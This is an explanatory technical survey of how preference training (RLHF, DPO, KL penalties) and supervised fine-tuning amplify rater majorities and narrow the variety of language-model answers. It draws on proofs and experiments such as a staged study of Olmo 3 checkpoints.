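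Their proof uses three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. In an illustrative example with $\eta=4.6$, 96% of users value *c* at 1, *a* at 0.22 and *b* at 0, while the other 4% value *b* at 1 and both *a* and *c* at 0. On average, *a* is worth 0.21 and *b* only 0.04, and users pick *a* over *b* 70% of the time. But *b* beats *c* 4.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% for *a*, because the minority almost always picks *b*. If *c* appears in the data 200 times as often as *a* or *b*, the comparisons with *c* determine the scores, and *b* scores higher than *a*.

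Without a cap this does no harm, since *c* scores far above both and the policy moves to *c*. But suppose the reference model hardly ever gives *c* and gives *a* and *b* about half the time each. A cap of $\ln 2$ stops the policy from moving to *c* but lets it put nearly all its probability on either *a* or *b*. RLHF moves it to *b*, and users get about a fifth of the value they could have had. With $\eta=7$ and a smaller minority, they get less than a fortieth. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares *a* with *b* directly.

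The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the reference model's answers. Developers often collect comparisons on samples from the reference model or one like it. Gölz and colleagues leave that case open and give only the lower bound of about $\eta$ for it. They also show that the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, which could matter for datasets that deliberately pair certain kinds of answers.

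### From worst cases to ordinary data

A policy can do well on average across the whole population but poorly for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to assistants that know something about their users, such as their age or settings. Their method uses one comparison per user to learn a single policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, it guarantees the factor $D(\eta)$ relative to the best single policy for each group, for all groups at once, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

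These guarantees cover the worst possible population, and distortion can be much lower in real ones. Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the result on held-out people's ratings. In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. $D(\eta)$ is then infinite, so the theory gives no bound, but the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the new method. With $\eta=4$, the new method's distortion is guaranteed to be at most 2.07 in the limit of unlimited data, and the measured value was 1.09.

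The coffee test didn't include standard RLHF, so it can't show how RLHF's exponential worst case compares with its usual performance. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether milder assumptions would guarantee lower distortion for RLHF.

Distortion measures benefit, not variety, and more varied answers can make it better or worse. In the coffee test, serving each of the four coffees a quarter of the time gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12 (lower is better). This beat ordinary Nash learning, which had raised the average value for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen kinds of reader and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The even mixture did much worse than Nash learning in this test, at 1.74 against 1.36, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

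## Proofs about the training objective: how a small majority becomes near certainty

When a share $p$ of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted scores record the split as a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this gap into the formula for the optimal policy shows how far training can then exaggerate the split:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

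Slocum and colleagues prove that, for both RLHF and DPO, the optimal odds of A are the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, times the reference model's odds.

### What the exponent does to a vote

At the usual values of $\beta$ (0.01 to 0.1), the exponent lies between 10 and 100. In the following example and the table, the reference model gives A and B equal probability. An 80–20 vote has odds of 4, and $4^{10}$ is about 1.05 million, so at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy gives the minority's answer about once in a million samples. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A.

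| Raters who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A majority of just over 61% is enough to give A a probability of 99% at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.01$, just over 51% is enough.

A small majority also becomes near certainty when there are more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the scores are the logarithms of these shares, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ outputs a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time. That probability is far too high if it is read as the model's confidence, so they expect the objective to harm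 calibration as well as variety.

In another of their examples, raters prefer a solution by synthetic geometry 60% of the time and one by coordinate geometry 40% of the time, but only coordinate geometry works on a certain hard problem. A policy that matched the raters would have a 99.4% chance of trying coordinate geometry at least once in ten attempts. The optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ would have only a 16% chance.

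Their example of two synonyms is weaker. They argue that if a person has no strong preference between the words, the optimal policy will still choose one of them nearly all the time. But by their own formula, an even vote stays even, and a 51–49 vote becomes only 60–40 at $\beta=0.1$. The less preferred word would nearly disappear only if $\beta$ were closer to 0.01, or if the reward model had learned a larger gap than the raters' choices justify.

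The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since only the ratio $r/\beta$ affects the optimum. Bradley-Terry fitting sets that scale when the fit is exact. In practice the fit is inexact, and Xiao and colleagues point out that $\beta$ can then serve as a correction. If a reward model's score gaps were ten times too small, $\beta=0.1$ would restore the raters' split. If the gaps were too large because the model had overfitted its training data, the same $\beta$ would amplify both the error and the majority.

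### Good answers that start out rare

The formula also has a consequence that doesn't depend on disagreement among raters. When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasise that this holds for every value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare good answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

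This case is typical of RL with verifiable rewards, where a correct answer usually earns 1 and an incorrect answer 0. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution 15% of the time, a second correct solution 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise.

| | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 15% | 1% | 84% |
| Optimal policy, $\beta=1$ | 32% | 2.1% | 66% |
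| Optimal policy, $\beta=0.1$ | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.02% |

The rare solution becomes more frequent as the wrong answers disappear, but the common one remains 15 times as likely. Training has preserved the reference model's uneven distribution over correct solutions, as it would have preserved an even one, so the policy has lost no variety among them.

If a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, the optimised policy makes the rare answer more likely when $\beta$ is below the reward gap divided by the gap in log reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. The common group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, while the rare group had a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of about −5.95, so the policy's preference should switch at $\beta = 0.25/1.90\approx0.13$. The optimised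 policy favoured the common group at $\beta=0.15$ and the rare group at $\beta=0.10$.

When $\beta$ is much smaller, almost any difference in reward decides the outcome. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$.

### Bias with a perfect reward model

These results might suggest that $\beta=1$ would solve the problem, as long as the reward model was accurate. Xiao and colleagues prove that it would not. They assume that the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that training finds the best one. Let $\rho$ be the reference model's probability of A when it has to choose between A and B. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy's probability of A, given the same choice, is

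$$\frac{\rho\,p}{\rho\,p+(1-\rho)(1-p)}.$$

For a divided vote this equals $p$ only if $\rho=\tfrac12$. If 80% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives B odds of 9 to 1, the optimal policy produces A only 31% of the time. When $\rho$ is close to 0 or 1, the result depends almost entirely on the reference model, whatever the vote. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case *preference collapse*. This bias can suppress the answer most raters prefer, so it is different from the amplification of majorities, although a small $\beta$ adds that too.

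To measure how lopsided reference models are, they then generated two random answers to each prompt and computed $\rho$, using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The values tended to be close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences between the same answers were much more evenly spread. The researchers are unsure why, but they suspect differences in length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it usually shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. Twenty extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, make an answer $2^{20}$ (about a million) times less likely, which is the same factor as the majority's advantage after an 80–20 vote at $\beta=0.1$.

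This measurement overstates the problem for users, who care more about whether an assistant recommends coffee or tea than about its exact wording. If all answers that recommend coffee have one reward and all answers that recommend tea have another, the formula also holds for the two groups, with each group's total reference probability in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)$. These totals can be similar even when two sampled sentences differ in probability by a factor of a million.

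Xiao and colleagues also show that only one penalty gives exact preference matching, in which the policy gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. Apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, that penalty is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, measures how widely a distribution is spread. The standard KL penalty is equivalent to this bonus only when $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. No useful language model does that, since most possible strings of tokens are nonsense.

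### Reverse and forward KL

Researchers often explain mode collapse by the direction of the KL divergence. The standard penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the *reverse* KL. It penalizes the policy for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but penalizes it little for leaving out answers that the reference model gives, so people call it "mode-seeking". The *forward* KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, heavily penalizes leaving answers out, so people call it "mass-covering". On this view, replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL should preserve variety.

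GX-Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because it comes from a different problem. The two names describe what happens when someone fits a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The curve can't match both peaks, so minimising the reverse KL makes it settle on one, while minimising the forward KL makes it stretch across both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so both divergences reach zero at the same distribution.

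In preference training, moreover, the policy isn't trying to match the reference model. It is moving towards the optimum of reward and penalty together, and the direction of the KL changes where that optimum lies. With the forward penalty, and provided that some answer with the highest reward has a positive reference probability, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

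where $\Lambda$ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. For votes between two answers with an even reference model, the two formulas give the following probabilities for the majority's answer.

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
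| 51% | 0.01 | 98% | 89% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 96.5% |
| 80% | 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 99.6% |

At small $\beta$, the minority keeps a larger share under the forward KL penalty than under the reverse, because its share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially. The difference could matter to someone who samples a hundred answers. But a policy that gives the majority's answer 96.5% of the time after an 80–20 vote hardly covers both views, and the strength of the penalty has a larger effect than its direction. Xiao and colleagues found that, among a broad family of divergences that includes both of these, only the reverse KL reproduces the vote when $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, as the row for $\beta=1$ illustrates.

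The KL direction isn't always a deliberate choice. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each sampled answer with others for the same prompt, may have estimated the forward KL when its designers intended the reverse.

### Is the KL penalty the cause or the protection?

Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. Others blame the maximisation of expected reward and treat the penalty as a partial protection. Much of this dispute disappears once the penalty is split into its two parts:

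$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

The second part favours answers that the reference model finds likely. Both this part and the expected reward are weighted averages over answers, and a weighted average is highest when all the weight goes to the single best answer. Only the entropy term favours spreading probability across answers. When developers choose $\beta=0.1$ so that the policy can move away from the reference model, they also cut the weight of the entropy term to a tenth of what preference matching requires. Slocum and colleagues object to this coupling and give the two parts separate weights.

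Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training instead of its end point. They study a policy that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and climbs the expected reward in infinitely small steps, without sampling noise. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and let $a_i$ be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Then

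$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j.$$

The training update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, so common outcomes get a larger push than rare ones of the same quality. Suppose A and B are both correct and start at 60% and 30%, while C is wrong and starts at 10%. A and B have the same advantage, but A gets twice the push. When C has fallen to 1%, A is at 79% and B at 20%. When C reaches 0.1%, A is at 91% and B at 9%.

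Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even among equally good outcomes, but their equation supports this only while worse outcomes remain possible. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example, C causes the drift, which weakens as C's probability falls, though in this idealised setting it never stops completely.

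They also say the equation holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But the objective in their theorem has no such penalty, and adding one replaces each reward $r(y)$ in the equation with $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. At the optimum this quantity is the same for every answer, so the drift stops there, with A and B back at their original ratio of 2 to 1.

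*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for training that samples its answers. The model chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, both GRPO and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm end with probability 1 on a single good answer. Whichever good answer is ahead tends to gain more from each update, and which one gets ahead can depend on chance. According to GX-Chen and colleagues' summary of the result, the optimum with a KL penalty keeps all the good answers in the same proportions as in the reference model.

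A KL penalty therefore preserves more variety than no penalty would, which agrees with Sinha and colleagues' description of it as a force that opposes collapse. At the usual strength, however, it preserves much less variety than the raters' votes contain. For an 80–20 vote and an even reference model, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 100% of the time with no penalty, 99.9999% at $\beta=0.1$, 80% at $\beta=1$ and 53% at $\beta=10$. Slocum and colleagues compare the results at $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, while defenders of the penalty compare the result without a penalty to any of the results with one.

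Papers also define mode collapse differently, which adds to the confusion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every answer a non-zero probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but if all the other answers together have a probability of one in a million, a user who asks the same question twenty times will almost certainly see only one answer.

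Researchers still disagree about what to change. Sinha and colleagues think that any penalty only works against a pressure that the expected reward keeps creating, so they change how the reward enters the update. Slocum and colleagues keep the expected reward and strengthen the entropy term, as do Xiao and colleagues. The proofs don't show which remedy works better, since each reaches its intended optimum under its own assumptions.

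### DPO with one label per pair

The formula with exponent $1/\beta$ assumes that each pair has enough votes to reveal the true split. Preference datasets often contain only one vote per pair, and DPO can then favour the chosen response even more strongly than the formula predicts. Azar and colleagues described this problem in 2023, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their argument.

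If a pair has only one label, with A preferred to B, the data look unanimous and the best-fitting gap between the implied rewards is infinite. The loss is 0.22 at a gap of 1.39, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so training can always improve the fit by making B even less likely. Normally $\beta$ sets how far the policy moves for a given preference. When the best-fitting gap is infinite, $\beta$ only affects how quickly the loss falls, and the KL penalty from which DPO was derived no longer limits how far the policy moves.

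If a thousand pairs would each divide raters 80–20 and each pair gets one label, about 800 labels will favour the majority's answer and 200 the minority's. A model that could memorise every label would become certain about all thousand pairs, including the 200 where most people disagree with it. On those 200 pairs, it would amplify the view of whichever rater happened to label them, which is a different failure from amplifying a majority.

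A reward model trained on single labels has the same loss and, in principle, the same problem. But according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, the separate reward model is an important restraint that DPO removes. Developers can stop training the reward model early, as Xiao and colleagues did, and then apply the KL penalty to scores that are still finite.

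Sharing parameters across prompts still restrains DPO, and developers stop training long before any gap becomes infinite. How much these two factors limit the problem depends on the model and the data. Theorists often exclude the problem by assumption. For example, *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that the loss reaches its minimum.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how Azar and colleagues identify the cause. They write a general objective that rewards a policy according to some function of the share $q$ of people who prefer its answer. DPO corresponds to the function $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.4 at 80%, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. Moving from 99% to 100% therefore adds infinitely more reward than moving from 50% to 99%. Their alternative uses $q$ itself, which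 can't exceed 1.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that bounding the gap isn't enough, because the losses of both methods constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. A policy can keep that ratio close to the reference model's while making both answers much less likely and moving the probability to texts no rater has seen.

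### When disagreement is error

Amplifying a majority is useful when the minority's votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues compare the effect of a small $\beta$ to majority voting, and suggest noisy labels as one reason quality fell when they moved towards matching the vote.

The exponent can be read here as a number of independent raters who all agree. If raters are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, ten raters who all choose A raise the odds that A is correct from even to $4^{10}$:1. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy treats an 80–20 split as if it were this unanimous vote. Under these assumptions, that much confidence in A, or more, would be justified if there were enough votes to be sure of the split.

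The justification depends on raters' mistakes being independent. If 60% of raters fall for the same fluent but misleading answer, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives that answer 98% of the time. The justification also doesn't apply where people want different things. Preferring tea to coffee isn't a mistake, so there is nothing for a larger sample of raters to correct.

Xiao and colleagues seek preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. This seems the right division, but the standard objective can't treat these prompts differently, because one $\beta$ applies to every prompt and the reward model receives the same kind of label for an arithmetic error as for a disliked joke. A developer who picks a small $\beta$ to suppress errors will also suppress minority tastes, and can't protect those tastes with a larger $\beta$ without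 preserving more of the errors.

### Policies that stop before the optimum

Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimal policy, partly by design. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to use early stopping as one way to limit bias. They argue that this can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the policy is still moving towards a biased target.

Their own results with standard RLHF suggest a moderate effect. When they trained Llama-2-7B with $\beta$ at 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the entropy of its output was 1.05, 1.01 and 0.92. A smaller $\beta$ gave less variety, as the theory predicts, but the change looks much smaller than the jump from 80% to 99.9999%. Entropy over all the tokens of a text isn't directly comparable with the odds between two answers, though, so the figures are little evidence of the effect's size.

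Stopping training early can leave a policy less varied than the optimum, as the example with two correct answers and one wrong one shows. If $\beta=0.001$, the optimal policy gives A and B in their original ratio of 2 to 1. But the penalty is so weak that it hardly affects early training, so the ratio first rises past about 4 to 1 as the wrong answer disappears, and returns to 2 to 1 only much later.

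Something similar may have happened in an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded either number equally, as long as the format was correct. With the standard objective, across a range of $\beta$ values and several random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

The equal-reward result explains why training didn't correct the base model's preference for 1. It doesn't explain why nearly every run stopped giving one of the two numbers, unless the base model hardly ever gave that number, and the paper doesn't report the base model's ratio. Nor does it explain why some runs settled on 2, since 1 would still have been the more common answer at the optimum. Those runs fit better with the theorem about sampled training, in which one answer gets ahead by chance and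 later updates reinforce it. A KL penalty should eventually reverse this drift, but a weak one may need far more than the roughly 500 steps in these runs.

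## Training experiments: at which stage the variety of answers is lost

To find the stage at which a model loses variety in its answers, researchers need copies of the model saved after each stage. Developers of commercial models rarely release these intermediate versions, so studies that separate the stages use small models that the researchers trained themselves or open models with published checkpoints.

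### SFT against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained two versions of LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, one with SFT alone and one with SFT followed by RLHF at $\beta=0.05$. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the unchanged SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. For general instructions, they used similar models that another group had released.

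Each model generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, which uses a classifier to estimate how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

Kirk and colleagues also measured variety across posts by pooling one summary of each. Here the RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the SFT model, as expected when the posts differ in content. They interpret the remaining gap as a sign that RLHF gives a model a preferred style whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 also used a reward model, but its summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's in wording and meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain the gap.

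The strength of the optimisation may explain it. Best-of-16 picks from 16 samples, so it can make a given summary at most 16 times as likely as it is in a single draw. RLHF has no such limit. At $\beta=0.05$, if one summary scores 1 point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. However, the researchers compared best-of-16 with the other methods only across posts, which gives little evidence about repeated answers to one prompt.

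The RLHF model's answers were less varied than the SFT model's, but a GPT-4 judge preferred them on both familiar and new kinds of prompt. RLHF also held up better than SFT on instructions with several steps, the test that differed most from the training data. However, when the summarisation models were tested on news articles instead of Reddit posts, quality fell by about the same amount for all three methods.

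This work's result is about summaries, though researchers often cite it as evidence that RLHF reduces diversity in general. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between the models. They suspect that their diversity measures suit short texts and that the RLHF model's longer answers distort the scores.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover variety by strengthening the KL penalty. This made the summaries worse, as expected, but it also made them less varied. The formula for the optimal policy predicts the opposite, since a larger $\beta$ should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The entropy measurements of Xiao and colleagues did change in the predicted direction. Kirk and colleagues don't explain their result. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, in which case the formula wouldn't apply.

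O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that SFT and reward-based training affect two kinds of variety differently. Token-level variety is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and output-level variety is how much its complete answers differ.

Whole answers can vary a lot even when each token varies little, because small chances of a different token add up. A model that gives its most likely token a probability of 99% at every step will produce the 200-token story made of those tokens only about 13% of the time. Conversely, a model may split its probability between "Sure" and "Certainly" and then tell the same joke either way.

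Other experiments suggest that variety is lost during SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) followed models through SFT on reasoning problems. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, because their probability converged on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer. Later reinforcement learning didn't reverse this.

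### Three routes from one base model

These studies disagree about which stage reduces the variety of answers, but they also used different data and tasks. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several training routes from one base model. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. All the models they studied have about 7 billion parameters.

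The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million worked solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT began from the Think model's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and RL with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero models had only RL with verifiable rewards.

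Including the base model, there are 13 checkpoints. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested topics. For the Think models, they removed the reasoning before comparing answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety retained |
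|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full recipes reduce the variety of the base model's answers. The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers among the 16, falls from about 3.4 to 1.8. For stories, it falls from 6.9 to 2.6.

Wording became more varied at the same time. On the story prompts, the Think model's score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Similarly, the four sentences about coffee make the same suggestion in different words.

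Only the DPO column is relevant to preference learning, because the RL stage used a program to check answers. But the DPO data contain no human disagreement. Many pairs match a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and the Instruct line adds pairs judged by a GPT model. The experiments therefore test how the DPO objective affects a model, but not what happens to the preferences of a minority of raters.

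### Why example answers can matter more than preferences

SFT caused the largest losses of variety, although it uses no reward score or KL penalty. It minimises $-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$ over the example answers, and this objective is lowest when the policy gives each answer as often as the examples do. If two similar teachers wrote all the examples, the best-fitting policy has the same narrow range of answers. When a prompt has only one example answer, training pushes the model towards that answer alone, much as a single label does in DPO.

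The Instruct line offers a natural test of this explanation. It began with a model that had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and more SFT, on examples from more sources, reduced that loss to 38%. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on machine-written data from several sources reduced the narrowing of a model's outputs, which supports the same explanation.

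The Olmo data can't isolate the effect of the number of sources, though, because the Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning and add new skills such as calling software functions. Karouzos and colleagues also note that any retraining of a collapsed model might restore some variety. The recovery varied by task. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the embedding distance rose from 0.09 to 0.28. For stories it rose only from 0.24 to 0.28, and on WildBench, a collection of requests from real users, it fell from 0.16 to 0.13.

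DPO's effect also varied by task, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the Instruct line's losses on six tasks, again as percentages of the base model's distance.

| Task | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Predicting a program's behaviour (CRUXEval) | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −49 | −9 | −4 |
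| Contested topics (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| User requests (WildBench) | −61 | −2 | −1 |

On the open-ended tasks in the last three rows, where people have most reason to want varied answers, SFT caused most of the loss. DPO's average loss of 23 points comes largely from the summary and reasoning tasks.

However, a later stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. The Instruct model began DPO with 62% of the base model's variety and lost 23 points, or 37% of what it had. The Think model began with 38% and lost 4 points, or about 11% of what it had. On the contested topics, DPO removed 11 points from the Instruct model, nearly a third of the variety it had before DPO. The small figures for DPO therefore don't show how much variety it would have removed from a model that still had most of the base model's variety.

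RL-Zero keeps nearly all of the base model's variety, partly because its training improved the model less. Its versions solve 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A GPT judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the KL penalty, as the Olmo developers did in the RL stage, may help to preserve or restore variety. But the study has no matching run with a penalty, and in theory a model trained without one should eventually settle on a single good answer. On one task, GSM8K, the RL stage sharply reduced the Instruct model's variety, by 37 points, while raising its accuracy from 77% to 80%.

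### How much of the loss is quality control

A base model's answers may vary partly because many of them are bad. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains most of the apparent loss of variety. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums, with five answers to each question.

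The chat model's answers to the controversial questions were about twice as similar to one another as the base model's, measured by the share of word stems that two answers have in common (0.36 against 0.17). GPT-4 also rated them far more helpful, with an average of 4.78 out of 5 against 2.21. GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer's content also appeared in the chat model's answer. When a base answer contained something the chat model's answer lacked, it was usually unhelpful.

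The chat model also combined views that the base model gave separately. The base model mostly answered yes-or-no questions on controversial topics with "yes" or "no", and its answer to the same question could change from one sample to the next. The chat model usually presented both sides in every sample. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from *distributional pluralism*, in which different answers express different views, to *Overton pluralism*, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views. A user who asks only once may learn more from an answer that covers this range.

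Prompting alone caused some of the similarity. Adding a few example answers to the base model's prompt, without changing its weights, raised the similarity on the forum questions from 0.11 to 0.24. The chat model's similarity was 0.34, so more than half of the increase appeared as soon as the base model started to behave like an assistant.

Covering several views takes space, and the chat model's answers to the controversial questions were on average 11 times as long as the base model's. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to these questions were even more alike (0.45) and only about a quarter as long as the chat model's, so similarity doesn't always come from putting more into each answer. The explanation also doesn't apply well to creative work, where someone who asks for a story gets a single story rather than a list of possibilities, and a hundred people who ask may get nearly the same one.

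The Olmo study allows a more direct test on tasks with checkable answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones. If training only removed mistakes, the distance among correct answers would stay the same.

| Test | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Think, all answers | Think, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with format rules (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 |
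| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

Karouzos and colleagues calculate that 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval remains when they count only correct answers, so most of it is genuine narrowing. The figure is 57–64% for the mathematics tests and under 10% for HumanEval. They report 38% for MBPP, but the averages in the table imply about 65%. The average structural distance between correct MBPP programs also falls from 0.93 to 0.59, which suggests substantial narrowing.

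The HumanEval figure is weak evidence for the quality-control view. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%). Its correct programs therefore come from a small set of probably easy problems, while the Think model's come from nearly the whole test. Easy problems may have fewer different solutions, which would make the base model look less varied than it is.

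DPO's large effect on news summaries was mostly an improvement. A GPT judge preferred the Instruct model's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the reference summaries 20% of the time before DPO and 95% of the time after it. On the algebra problems, however, the distance between correct answers fell by about 40% while accuracy dropped from 56% to 51%. The pattern was the same on geometry problems. On GSM8K, DPO made the correct answers more varied and accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. DPO can therefore make correct answers less varied without improving accuracy, but it doesn't always do so.

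### What narrow answers do to majority voting

A loss of variety can matter even on problems with one right answer, because a common way to improve accuracy is to sample many solutions and take the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, though at 93% it had little room to improve.

Two models with similar accuracy make a fairer comparison. On the algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

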